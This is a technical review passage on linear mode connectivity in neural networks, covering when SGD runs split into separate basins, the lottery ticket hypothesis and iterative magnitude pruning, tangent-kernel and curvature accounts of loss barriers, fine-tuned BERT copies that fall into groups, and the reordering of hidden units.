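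The learning-rate warmup helps to rule out a drop in the learning rate as the cause of the early gain in stability. Warmup lasted for 2% of training, so the learning rate was still rising at 0.5%, when stability had already improved greatly. Networks perturbed at initialisation and at 0.5% also both go through the same period of large steps afterwards. The early gain must therefore come from a change in the network itself.

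The boundary between the phases therefore looks less absolute. Stability continued to increase throughout training, and a larger change could still push a network that was stable to SGD noise into another basin. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly reports that as random perturbations during training get larger, the barrier between the final networks grows until they are no longer linearly connected. A network is thus stable to disturbances up to a certain size, and Frankle and colleagues' splitting point is the time at which that size exceeds the noise of ordinary training.

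The term "butterfly effect" comes from the study of chaotic systems, in which small differences typically grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the distance between the two copies and in the barrier, and found it in neither. The size of the initial change barely affected the average growth curves. But the change did affect what the networks learned. Copies with a larger barrier between them differed more in their internal responses to the same images, and averaging their outputs generally gave better accuracy than averaging the outputs of two similar copies.

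Training that starts from a pre-trained network resembles a very late split, so one would expect it to be stable. This held for image classifiers. ResNet-50s pre-trained on one CIFAR dataset and then trained on the other were generally much less sensitive than networks that started from random weights, especially after longer pre-training. But for BERT, a language model, the trend sometimes reversed. On two of the five language tasks, Kwok and colleagues found the largest barriers when they started from the version pre-trained for 2 million steps, rather than 20,000 or 200,000. More training therefore does not always make a network more stable, at least when the task changes after the split.

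### Sensitivity in language-model pre-training

Two studies from November 2026 examine this question in the pre-training of language models, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text. Both measure how much the resulting models disagree. This differs from the barrier, because two models can disagree on many individual predictions even when the loss stays flat along the line between them.

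Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At ten points in the run, they made a copy with a tiny random change, of size 10⁻⁵, and trained it on the same batches as the original. After a change at step 2,000, the two models' top predictions differed for 35.7% of tokens 200 steps later, though their loss on new text was nearly the same. After a change at step 4,000, their top predictions still matched for about 99% of tokens 1,000 steps later. In a test of physical common sense, the change at step 2,000 altered 28 of 200 answers but left the score unchanged at 56%, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

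Across three seeds, the most sensitive points came between 30% and 70% of the way through training. This appears to contradict the finding that sensitivity fades within the first few per cent, but these experiments follow the models for 200 to 2,000 steps and do not establish where they would be at the end of training.

The learning rate also accounts for most of the variation across the ten points, where its correlation with how far apart the two models' updates ended up was 0.98. The small gap at step 4,000 may therefore largely reflect smaller steps. Frankle and colleagues ruled out this explanation for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by restarting the learning rate schedule, but Liu and colleagues did not run a similar control.

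Liu and colleagues also found that changing Adam's running record of past gradients had about as much effect as changing the weights. An exact copy of a network trained with Adam must therefore include this record at the splitting point, because the weights alone do not determine the next step.

A single change had a much smaller effect when training continued from an existing model with about 1.5 billion weights. In a comparison using an optimiser that combines Adam with another method, a different stream of training data had changed the top choice for 8.7% of tokens after 1,000 steps, while no single change had altered more than 1.9%. At this stage, noise that continues at every step evidently matters more than one small change.

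Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, come closer to the original splitting experiment. They trained small language models that read text one byte at a time, split them at several points, and gave the copies the same remaining data in different orders. To measure disagreement, they averaged the copies' predictions and calculated how much lower the loss of the combined prediction was than the average loss of the copies. They then compared this with the value for models that shared neither initialisation nor data order. If b is the amount of training before the split and T the total, the share of disagreement that the copies lose is approximately

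0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

A split halfway through training removes about 63% of the disagreement found between fully independent models. For a split at 3% of training, where ResNet-20 becomes stable, the formula gives a reduction of only 18%. The formula cannot hold for a split at the very end, where the copies are identical and don't disagree at all, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested splits from 0.5% to 62.5% of training.

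Within that range the decline is smooth, with no sign of a boundary between two phases. The barrier could still show such a boundary, since copies that settle in the same basin early can end up in different parts of it. But the smooth decline does show that the order of the data still affects a language model's individual predictions well past the point at which image classifiers become linearly connected.

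## How is connectivity tied to pruned networks that still train well?

Frankle and colleagues also applied instability analysis to sparse networks, which keep only a small share of their weights. They found that very sparse networks produced by the leading pruning procedure train to full accuracy only when they are stable, meaning that two copies trained with different SGD noise end up linearly mode connected. Later experiments support this link but have not established that stability makes sparse networks accurate.

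### The lottery ticket hypothesis and iterative magnitude pruning

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero and keeping them there. A trained network can often lose 90% of its weights and recover its accuracy with a little more training. But a network that is this sparse from the start of training usually ends up less accurate than the full one.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin conjectured that a randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork that can train alone, from the same initial weights, to the accuracy of the whole network in no more steps. They called it a winning ticket because its weights happened to have received good initial values. On MNIST, these values affected how far a fully connected network could be pruned. Its winning tickets kept the original accuracy until only about 2.9% of the weights remained, but when Frankle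 and Carbin put new random values in the same positions, accuracy fell below the original with 21.1% remaining.

They found these subnetworks by iterative magnitude pruning (IMP). In the more general form that Frankle and colleagues introduced in 2020, it works as follows:

1. Initialise a network at random, train it for k steps and save its weights, W_k.
2. Train it to the end.
3. Remove the smallest of the remaining weights, typically 20% of them, ignoring their signs.
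4. Rewind every surviving weight to its value in W_k.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is sparse enough.

The result is the saved weights and a mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which weights survive. After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, so eight rounds leave 16.8%. Every round is a nearly complete training run, so IMP takes far more compute than training the full network once. It is used to find out, in retrospect, which subnetworks could have trained alone.

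In the 2018 work, k was always 0. When k is greater than 0, the subnetwork's weights are no longer random, so Frankle and colleagues do not call it a winning ticket. For any k, a subnetwork is full-accuracy if it trains to the accuracy of the unpruned network.

### Pruned networks rewound to initialisation

IMP worked on small networks, but other groups soon found that on larger ones it did no better than removing weights at random. Frankle and colleagues reproduced both outcomes with k = 0, then tested each subnetwork for stability. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last two accuracy columns are controls, one with a random mask of the same sparsity and the other with the IMP mask and new random initial weights.

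| Network | Weights kept | Unpruned | IMP | Random mask | New initial weights | IMP network stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3.5% | 98.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 97.5 | yes |
| ResNet-20 | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 88.8 | no |
| ResNet-20, low learning rate | 8.6% | 88.8 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 84.7 | yes |
| ResNet-20, warmup | 8.6% | 89.7 | 89.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 | yes |
| VGG-16 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 91.0 | no |
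| VGG-16, low learning rate | 5.5% | 91.7 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 90.2 | yes |
| VGG-16, warmup | 1.5% | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 | yes |
| ResNet-50 | 30% | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 73.4 | no |
| Inception-v3 | 30% | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 75.5 | no |

Every stable IMP subnetwork came within 0.2 points of the unpruned network, and every unstable one lost at least 2.4 points. Frankle and Carbin had chosen the low learning rates and the warmup to make IMP succeed, without considering stability, so it is informative that these settings also made the subnetworks stable.

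Some of these successes are measured against a lower baseline, though, because the gentler settings also made the unpruned networks less accurate. With a low learning rate, ResNet-20's subnetwork matches the accuracy of its unpruned network, but at 89.0% it barely beats the subnetwork trained with standard settings, which counts as a failure at 88.5% and has about twice as many weights. The clearest improvement is VGG-16 with warmup, which reached 93.2% with 1.5% of its weights, compared with 90.9% at the same size without warmup.

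### Rewinding to a later step

Since unpruned networks become stable early in training, Frankle and colleagues tried rewinding to later values of k. The IMP subnetworks that had failed at k = 0 became stable when rewound to step 500 for ResNet-20 (0.8% of training), step 1,000 for VGG-16 (1.6%), epoch 5 for ResNet-50 (5.5%) and epoch 6 for Inception-v3 (3.5%). They reached full accuracy when rewound to about the same points. Their training error also fell, reaching zero for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, so the failures at k = 0 were partly failures to fit the training data.

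For ResNet-50, this was long before the unpruned network became stable at epoch 18. So pruning can make a network more stable, but only with a suitable mask. Except in LeNet, the subnetworks with random masks or new initial weights were unstable and less accurate at every rewinding point.

All of these results are for one sparsity per network, chosen as the most extreme at which IMP could still succeed for some k. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, Frankle and colleagues also tested many other sparsities, and found three ranges:

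| Weights kept, ResNet-20 | Weights kept, VGG-16 | Which subnetworks can reach full accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| more than 80% | more than 16.8% | both random and IMP subnetworks |
| 80% to 13.4% | 16.8% to 1.2% | only IMP subnetworks |
| less than 13.4% | less than 1.2% | neither |

Stability and full accuracy coincide only in part of the middle range, when ResNet-20 keeps between 51.2% and 13.4% of its weights and VGG-16 keeps between 6.9% and 1.5%. A network with more weights can reach full accuracy without being stable, as the unpruned ResNet-20 does when trained from initialisation. A subnetwork with too few weights can be stable and still not reach full accuracy, although its error drops when it becomes stable.

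### Does stability make a sparse network accurate?

The 2020 evidence is that, as k grows, the barrier falls below 2 points at about the same step where the accuracy loss falls below 0.2 points. Any change in the first few hundred steps that reduces both would produce the same pattern, even if neither affected the other.

Frankle and colleagues found exceptions showing that stability does not guarantee full accuracy. At low learning rates, the subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were stable at every rewinding point but did not reach full accuracy at the latest ones. LeNet's random subnetworks had only a slight rise in error between trained copies, but they were less accurate than the full network.

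*Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* rules out the simplest common cause of connectivity and successful pruning, the number of training steps before the rewinding point. With all the training data, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 needed 400 steps before IMP could find good subnetworks. But 200 steps were enough when the network trained on only the easiest images, those on which networks make the smallest errors early in training. Training on these images also lowered the barrier between copies of the unpruned network. Across many choices of training data, this barrier predicted the sparse network's final accuracy better than the unpruned network's accuracy at the rewinding point did. The unpruned networks were not yet stable at these points, so the size of the barrier predicts success even before it reaches zero.

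### What the mask carries back to the rewinding point

Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) computes its mask from the sizes of weights at the end of training and applies it to weights from near the beginning. This makes sense if the pruned network trains back to roughly the solution that produced the mask. If it trains to a different region of weight space, the mask is based on weights from the wrong region.

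In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020), Evci, Ioannou and colleagues found that their lottery tickets returned to the pruned solution from which the mask came. The tickets started in that solution's basin of attraction, the region from which training leads to the same minimum, and learned nearly the same function again. This suggests how stability could help, because a network that SGD noise easily diverts is unlikely to return to that solution.

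In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested the idea between successive rounds of IMP. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and measured the error barrier between each round's trained network and the next round's, which has 20% fewer weights. At higher sparsities, the two networks were linearly mode connected if and only if both had full accuracy. On CIFAR-10, rewinding to step 0 or 250 gave neither connectivity nor full accuracy, while rewinding to step 2,000 gave both. This link between connectivity and accuracy is an empirical finding, because they used the straight-line version of the barrier, which does not rise just because one of the networks is worse.

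Geometrically, a mask confines the network to the part of weight space where the pruned coordinates are zero. Paul and colleagues conclude that a round succeeds when this smaller space still passes through the low-error region around the previous solution. The unpruned network and the first pruned one can lack a connection even when both are accurate, because the unpruned network is not yet stable and the pruned one has so many weights left that it can find another good solution. On ImageNet there was also a barrier between the earliest and the sparsest full-accuracy networks, although each was connected to the next. (According to *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025), a single reordering of hidden units can align two such sequences round by round.)

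To explain how SGD gets back to the region, Paul and colleagues moved the rewound network in a random direction, by the same distance that pruning 20% of its weights would move it. They then trained it and measured the barrier between the result and the network trained without this disturbance. In every round where IMP succeeded, the random disturbance did not lead to a barrier either. Successful rewinding points therefore tolerate disturbances much larger than SGD noise.

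The same geometry explains why IMP has to be gradual. Suppose that the error near a trained network with n remaining weights rises quadratically, with curvature λᵢ in direction i. The network can then move rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ) in that direction before the error has risen by ε. If pruning moves the network a distance R, and the remaining space points in a random direction, that space is likely to meet the low-error region only if the pruned fraction f satisfies, approximately,

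f < (1/n) Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²).

Each term is close to 1 in a flat direction and close to 0 in a steep one, so the flatter the surroundings, the more weights one round can remove. The formula accurately predicted when random pruning would fail. Removing the smallest weights sometimes worked slightly beyond the limit, because these weights tend to lie along flatter directions. The surroundings also get steeper as the network gets sparser, so the limit falls with each round. By adjusting the fraction of weights removed in each round, Paul and colleagues reached a given sparsity on CIFAR-100 in 7 rounds instead of 11.

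### Attempts to change stability directly

A better test of causation would be to make a network stable by some means other than a later rewinding point and see whether its accuracy improves. McDermott and Parhi (2025), in *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation*, came close to this test. They ran IMP with k = 0, but chose the masks by training on distilled data, a few synthetic images per class designed to have the same effect on training as the real dataset. They then trained the resulting subnetworks on real data. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-10 on ten classes of ImageNet, these subnetworks were stable at initialisation, while the unpruned networks and ordinary IMP subnetworks were not. However, their training loss was higher, which is further evidence that stability alone is not enough for accuracy.

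The stable masks were a good starting point for IMP. On subsets of ImageNet, ordinary IMP with k = 0 found no full-accuracy subnetworks with less than 10% of the weights. When McDermott and Parhi ran the first eight rounds with distilled data and then continued with ordinary IMP, they found full-accuracy subnetworks at much higher sparsities and did about as well as rewinding to the third epoch. This is the most direct evidence that stability helps IMP, because every weight still went back to its initial value. It is not conclusive, because the distilled masks also change the loss landscape in other ways. In the CIFAR-10 network, for example, the curvature along individual weights varied only about half as much as with ordinary IMP masks at 60% sparsity.

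Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find A Winning Sign*, changed the initial weights instead. They pruned a network without rewinding its weights, then gave its mask and the signs of its surviving weights to a new network with random magnitudes. On CIFAR-100 this network was unstable and inaccurate. When they also kept the trained parameters of the normalisation layers, it became much more stable and matched the accuracy of the original pruned network, and the barrier between the two was low. They then altered the pruning stage so that the normalisation parameters could be reinitialised too. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 27% of its weights reached 74.7% accuracy with the altered method, compared with 73.2% using signs from the unaltered method and 75.3% for the unpruned network.

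Stability and accuracy again rose together, without a change in the rewinding point, but each intervention affected both, so the experiments cannot separate them. A common mask and common signs also seem to provide much of the connectivity that a shared initialisation does, since the new network and the one that supplied the signs had different initial magnitudes.

### Other accounts of what a good mask preserves

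A useful mask can be found without fully training the network first. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, froze a ResNet-20 at step 3,000 and searched for the mask that best preserved the unpruned network's outputs. The resulting subnetwork kept 1.44% of the weights and reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 320 epochs, while IMP reached 80.9% in 3,058. Both are far below the roughly 92% of an unpruned ResNet-20, so the comparison applies to sparsities at which no subnetwork reaches full accuracy.

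Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, question whether a ticket has to relearn the old solution. They studied tiny networks that evaluate logical formulas, where they could see what each hidden unit detects. In one example, a network that kept a quarter of the weights at their initial values reached 85.6% accuracy before further training and 96.3% after, compared with 97.8% for the full network. But the sparse network often used a different hidden unit to detect a given part of the formula. Bebchuk and Shavit infer that a mask preserves a set of features that can work together, rather than particular weights. They caution that this may not hold for larger networks, and Evci and colleagues' image classifiers relearned almost the same function.

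*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* points to a possible common cause of stability and ease of pruning: the top singular vectors of each layer, which are the directions in which the layer's weights act most strongly. Removing small weights approximately preserves these directions, and averaging two distant networks works well when they share them. The top directions also settle earlier in training than the others, and a network could gain both properties once they have settled, without either property causing the other. This evidence is also correlational. A decisive test would have to fix these directions in an untrained network and see whether stability and accuracy both follow.

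## Why does a shared start keep two runs connected, and when does it fail?

When copies of a network split after the first part of training, SGD noise still moves them apart, yet the loss usually stays flat on the line between them. The simplest explanation is that the network's output is almost a linear function of its weights near the shared start, which would make the loss convex there. Other work describes the loss landscape that would produce this pattern, or explains why noise keeps a network in the region it has reached. None of these accounts reliably predicts which runs will be connected. This is clearest in fine-tuning, where some copies of a single pre-trained language model end up with large loss barriers between them.

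### If the output were linear in the weights

Write f(W) for a network's output on some input, and suppose that around the shared start W₀ it follows its tangent,

f(W) = f(W₀) + J(W − W₀),

where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at W₀. Averaging the weights of two networks then averages their outputs:

f(aW₁ + (1 − a)W₂) = a f(W₁) + (1 − a) f(W₂).

The usual losses, such as cross-entropy and squared error, are convex functions ℓ of the output. The value of a convex function at an average is never more than the average of its values, so

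ℓ(f(aW₁ + (1 − a)W₂)) ≤ a ℓ(f(W₁)) + (1 − a) ℓ(f(W₂)).

This is true for every example and therefore for the average loss, which never rises above the straight line between its values at the two ends. Error is not convex, but the same assumption limits it. If both networks give the right class the highest output, so does the average of their outputs. An in-between network can therefore get an image wrong only if at least one of the ends does. Between two networks with 8% error, the error could reach at most 16%, far from random guessing.

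The shared start matters because the tangent depends on W₀ and is accurate only near it, so two runs from different initialisations have no tangent in common. The argument also requires the network to be linear in its weights, not just in its inputs. Altıntaş and colleagues trained stacks of linear layers, which are linear in their inputs but not in their weights, because the layers multiply weights together. With Adam, these networks had large barriers.

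Very wide networks trained in small steps provably stay close to their linear approximation at initialisation. Theorists describe this regime with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. If the kernel stays constant, the network trains exactly like its linear approximation.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tested how far ordinary networks depart from this regime, mainly with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a network normally up to some epoch, then replaced it with a tangent model, its linear approximation in the weights at that point, and trained that instead. Models linearised at initialisation did badly. Waiting three or four epochs before linearising cut the error to a third or less, but the tangent model matched a network trained normally for 200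 epochs only if it was preceded by 30 to 90 epochs of normal training.

The barrier between copies disappeared much sooner, after two to five shared epochs. Copies that split at epoch 5 are therefore connected even though the tangent at epoch 5 cannot reproduce the networks they become. The kernel also kept changing slowly and steadily after the barrier disappeared, even with a constant learning rate. So real networks do not enter a strictly linear regime at the splitting point.

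The networks may still be linear enough for the argument to work approximately. Fort and colleagues repeated the comparison with normal training at a very low learning rate, which beat the tangent model only when the switch came in the first few epochs. Its advantage shrank together with the barrier. The group also mapped the test error on the plane through two copies and the network they split from. The tangent model's predictions roughly matched the real error across this plane when the split was late, but not when it was early.

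Much of what ordinary training gains after the first few epochs thus seems to depend on large steps, which slowly change the tangent. Keeping the loss flat on the line between the two copies requires much less than a tangent that stays accurate throughout training, because it depends only on the loss in the one direction that separates them. However, the evidence is only that the barrier, the rate at which the kernel changes and ordinary training's advantage over the tangent model all fall in the same few epochs. No experiment changed one of these while holding the others fixed.

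### Ridges on a mountainside

Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, asked when the barrier forms. They split a ResNet-20 training run on CIFAR-10 into copies at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15, and measured the training error between the copies throughout the rest of training.

Copies that split at initialisation had a wide region of high error between them throughout training. Those that split after an epoch or two descended together at first, but within 10 to 20 further epochs a lower barrier formed between them and remained. Copies that split at epoch 15 had only a small barrier between them. Singh and colleagues compare this to two hikers descending a foggy mountain with ridges at many heights. If the hikers lose each other near the summit, they may come down on opposite sides of a high ridge, but if they lose each other lower down, only small ridges can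 separate them.

Two further measurements fit this picture. When the copies split earlier, the angle between them at the split point was larger, and the direction from one copy to the other settled sooner. But the picture is closer to a description than an explanation, because it doesn't account for why the landscape has high ridges only near the top.

Singh and colleagues also derived a formula for the height of the barrier. Let d be the difference between the two copies' weights, and H₁ and H₂ the matrices of second derivatives of the loss at each copy, which measure curvature. At a minimum the slope is zero, so to second order the loss at a fraction a of the way from copy 1 to copy 2 is

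L(W₁) + ½a² dᵀH₁d, as estimated from copy 1, and

L(W₂) + ½(1 − a)² dᵀH₂d, as estimated from copy 2.

Weighting the estimates by 1 − a and a, and subtracting the chord between the two losses, gives

barrier at a ≈ ½a(1 − a) dᵀ(aH₁ + (1 − a)H₂)d.

If the curvature is the same at both ends, the highest point is the midpoint, where the formula gives dᵀHd/8. The barrier therefore depends on the distance between the copies and on the curvature along the line between them. Two networks can be far apart without a barrier if the loss is flat along that line, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example.

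The formula came reasonably close to the measured barriers for ResNet-20, and closer still when only one layer was interpolated. The derivation does not guarantee this accuracy, even for copies that are close together, because when the slope is zero at both ends, dᵀHd is no larger than the order of the terms left out. For the toy landscape (θ − 1)²(θ + 1)², which Singh and colleagues use to illustrate how barriers arise, the formula gives a barrier of 4 between the two minima, but the true barrier is 1.

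### How noise keeps a network in place

Curvature also affects where SGD goes when the loss is flat. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain this with a particle in a valley of height

V(x, y) = ½g(y)x².

The floor of the valley, at x = 0, has height zero for every y, while g(y) sets how steep the walls are at that point. Without noise, a particle on the floor stays where it is. Noise of strength T keeps knocking it sideways, to an average squared distance of T/g(y). Once it is up on a wall, the slope also pushes it along the valley, towards the place where the walls are less steep. Averaged over the sideways motion, the particle moves as if the floor had a height of

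½T ln g(y).

The published formula lacks the factor ½, which does not affect the argument. In the long run, the particle spends half as much time where the walls are four times as steep. Physicists call such a force entropic because it depends on how much room the particle has to move. The particle's average height is ½T everywhere along the valley, so differences in height do not cause the drift. In training, the counterpart of T is roughly the learning rate divided by the batch size.

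Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this force in real networks by training Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different initialisations and joining them with AutoNEB, the chain-relaxing method of Draxler and colleagues. The loss was often lower along the path than at its ends, but the curvature rose sharply towards the middle, both in the most curved direction and summed over all directions.

Di Carlo and colleagues then placed a network partway along a path and trained it with SGD, moving it back to the nearest point on the path every 15 steps, because doing so after every step would have removed the sideways motion that produces the force. The network drifted to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way. It drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the theory predicts, and Adam and momentum strengthened the effect. Without the correction, the networks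 moved off in other directions, so the experiment shows a force along the path but not where free training would end up.

In their splitting experiments, they had found a similar hump in curvature on the straight line between copies with a shared start. When the copies are split later in training, this hump remains after the hump in loss has gone. They measured each hump by the ratio of the highest to the lowest value on the line. For both ResNet-20 and ResNet-110, the loss had the larger ratio when the split was early, and the curvature had the larger ratio when it was later. The split time at which the two ratios cross means little, though, because loss and curvature are different quantities.

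Entropic forces can therefore explain why a network stays near where it has settled, even when flat paths lead elsewhere, but not why the loss is flat between two copies. Di Carlo and colleagues measured the drift only on curved paths between independently trained networks, so we can only infer from the curvature that a similar force acts on the straight line between two copies.

### Fine-tuned image classifiers

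Fine-tuning continues the training of a pre-trained network on a new task, usually with less data. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it separately on chest X-rays and on photographs, clip art and quick sketches of everyday objects. Each task had 50,000 training images. For comparison, they trained other ResNet-50s on the same tasks from random weights.

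In one study, two networks fine-tuned on the same task had no barrier between them, and some networks on the straight line between them performed slightly better than either one. Networks trained from random weights had clear barriers, which were only slightly smaller when both runs started from the same random weights. This agrees with Frankle and colleagues' finding that a shared initialisation is not enough to prevent a barrier between large networks.

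The fine-tuned networks were also closer together, but distance does not fully explain the result. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks were 178 apart, while two trained from random weights were 822 apart. On X-rays the distances were similar, at 200 and 255, yet only the pair trained from random weights had a barrier.

Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated between copies of a pre-trained network that were fine-tuned on different kinds of pictures, such as clip art and photographs, with the same 345 classes. Accuracy rose in the middle of the line between them instead of falling. The copies were apparently all in one basin because they started from the same pre-trained network, even though they were fine-tuned on different data.

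The fine-tuned networks were in one basin but still made different mistakes. On clip art, one network was right and the other wrong on 1,203 images for a fine-tuned pair and 1,631 for a pair trained from random weights. The fine-tuned pair would be expected to differ on fewer images because its networks were more accurate. But about 16% of each fine-tuned network's mistakes were on images that the other got right, compared with about 13% for the networks trained from random weights.

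### Text classifiers that fall into groups

For image classifiers, then, pre-training looked like a sufficient shared start. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that it was not sufficient for text. They studied many fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained BERT on each of three tasks:

- MNLI, where the network decides whether one sentence follows from another (100 copies).
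- QQP, where it decides whether two questions ask the same thing (100 copies).
- CoLA, where it decides whether a sentence is grammatical (48 copies).

The copies for MNLI and QQP differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the new final layer. The CoLA copies appear to have differed only in data order.

Juneja and colleagues compared pairs of copies using the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any part of the line between them. The gap can be large even when the ordinary barrier is zero, because it includes a hump between two dips in the loss. They measured the loss at every tenth of the line, on 512 examples of ordinary test data, and sorted the copies into two groups, with small gaps between copies in the same group.

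They then tested the copies on unusual inputs. An MNLI classifier can often succeed by checking whether the two sentences use the same words. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this shortcut fails, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". The table gives the mean score of each group. F1 and the Matthews correlation measure accuracy in a way that allows for classes of unequal size.

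| Task and measure | Ordinary data, larger group | Ordinary data, smaller group | Unusual data, larger group | Unusual data, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy (%) | 84.4 | 83.9 | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP, F1 (%) | 87.9 | 87.2 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The clearest case is MNLI, where the 12 networks in the smaller group treated sentences almost as unordered collections of words, while the larger group was more sensitive to grammar. Even the larger group scored below the 50% expected from guessing on HANS, and its members varied widely. On QQP, the two groups' behaviour differed by just over one point, and on CoLA the smaller group was a single network.

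More training did not merge the groups. On QQP, some networks near the boundary moved to the larger group, but those near the centre of either group moved further in. Reordering the networks' hidden units to align them did not help either, because they were already aligned by the alignment algorithm's measure. A curved path connected the MNLI groups with almost constant loss on ordinary data, but networks along it did badly on HANS.

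Several of Juneja and colleagues' checks complicate the link between a barrier and a strategy. The groups also differed on ordinary data, and for QQP they differed more clearly there than on unusual data. The plain distance between two networks predicted their behaviour about as well as the convexity gap. Copies of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture but longer pre-training, had barriers of similar size but did not form clear groups.

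The new final layer may be part of the cause, since its random weights meant that the MNLI and QQP copies did not start from exactly the same network. When Juneja and colleagues trained the final layer alone before training the whole network, the convexity gaps shrank greatly and the groups largely disappeared. Training the final layer alone is a convex problem, so every run should reach nearly the same solution before the rest of the network is trained. Even when runs start with the same final layer, data order can produce a barrier, as the one outlier on CoLA shows.

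Juneja and colleagues suggested, based on RoBERTa's results, that longer pre-training might prevent the groups from forming. In 2025 experiments by Kwok and colleagues, however, the BERT with the longest pre-training had the largest barriers on two of five language tasks, which is evidence against any simple version of this idea. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training objective, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of pre-training length.

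Recent work on merging language models still relies on connectivity. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that connectivity is likely because fine-tuned models share a long training history and large models have many more weights than they need, but it adds that neither reason guarantees that any two fine-tuned models can be merged safely. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) uses linear mode connectivity to justify mixing the weights of two versions of a language model, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length before answering. These arguments are plausible, but the BERT results mean that connectivity has to be checked for each pair.

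### Does a barrier mean that two networks learned different things?

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues called two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their loss unaffected. For example, a network that recognises birds by shape differs mechanistically from one that relies on the background, because changing the background affects only the second network's loss. They conjectured that two networks must be mechanistically different if the line between them has a barrier that no symmetry of the architecture removes. They showed this for a network with one hidden layer in a simplified setting, and tested it experimentally in other settings.

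The experiments added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that indicated the class. Networks trained with the boxes relied on them, unlike networks trained without them. Loss stayed low along a curve with one bend between the two kinds of network, but the straight line between them had a barrier, even after the hidden units were reordered.

Lubana and colleagues also took networks trained on images with boxes and fine-tuned them on images without boxes. At low and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box whenever one was present. At a high learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped using the box. If every image in the original training had a reliable box, a barrier appeared even at low learning rates, because the network had learned nothing about the pictures themselves and fine-tuning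 had to teach it a new way to classify them.

A failure to remove a shortcut can be hard to notice. In one test, a ResNet-18 was trained on a set of images, 60% of which had boxes, and then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images at a medium learning rate. It correctly classified 75.7% of clean test images, but only 23.6% of images with boxes in random positions. When the picture was replaced but the box was kept, the model still predicted the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time.

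Lubana and colleagues then designed a training method that deliberately creates a barrier. It raises the loss on the line to the original network and makes the internal responses to images with and without boxes more similar. Accuracy was 74.1% on clean images and 73.4% with random boxes, and the best results required both parts of the method. This shows that fine-tuning can remove the shortcut, but it is weaker evidence about barriers, because the method also trains the network directly to ignore the box.

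The conjecture has to exclude symmetries because a barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function, such as Freeman and Bruna's network and its copy with two hidden units swapped. An alignment algorithm may miss the right reordering, so a barrier that remains after alignment does not prove that the networks differ. The conjecture is also hard to refute, because two networks that have a barrier but respond alike to every change tested may still differ on an untested one.

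Flat loss along the line between two networks does not prove that they are similar either, and Lubana and colleagues do not claim that it does. In a linear model, any two solutions are connected, whichever input features they use. Fort and colleagues found that copies within one basin still disagreed on a substantial number of test images, though less than copies in different basins. This disagreement kept shrinking as the split moved later in training, even after the barrier had reached zero.

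## Could reordering hidden units connect independently initialised networks?

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them, because their hidden units are in different orders. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that differences in order account for the barriers between most networks that SGD finds. If they are right, one could usually reorder the units of one network and then average it with another that started from different random weights, without a barrier between them. Their experiments fit the conjecture but fall well short of establishing it. The reorderings they found removed the barrier between some small networks on easy datasets but made no difference to deep ones.

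### Reordering the units of a layer

A fully connected layer takes a list of numbers z, multiplies it by the weights W, adds the biases b, and applies a function σ to each entry of the result:

z_next = σ(Wz + b).

Row i of W holds the incoming weights of unit i. To reorder the units, choose a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and set

W′ = PW, b′ = Pb, W′_next = W_next Pᵀ,

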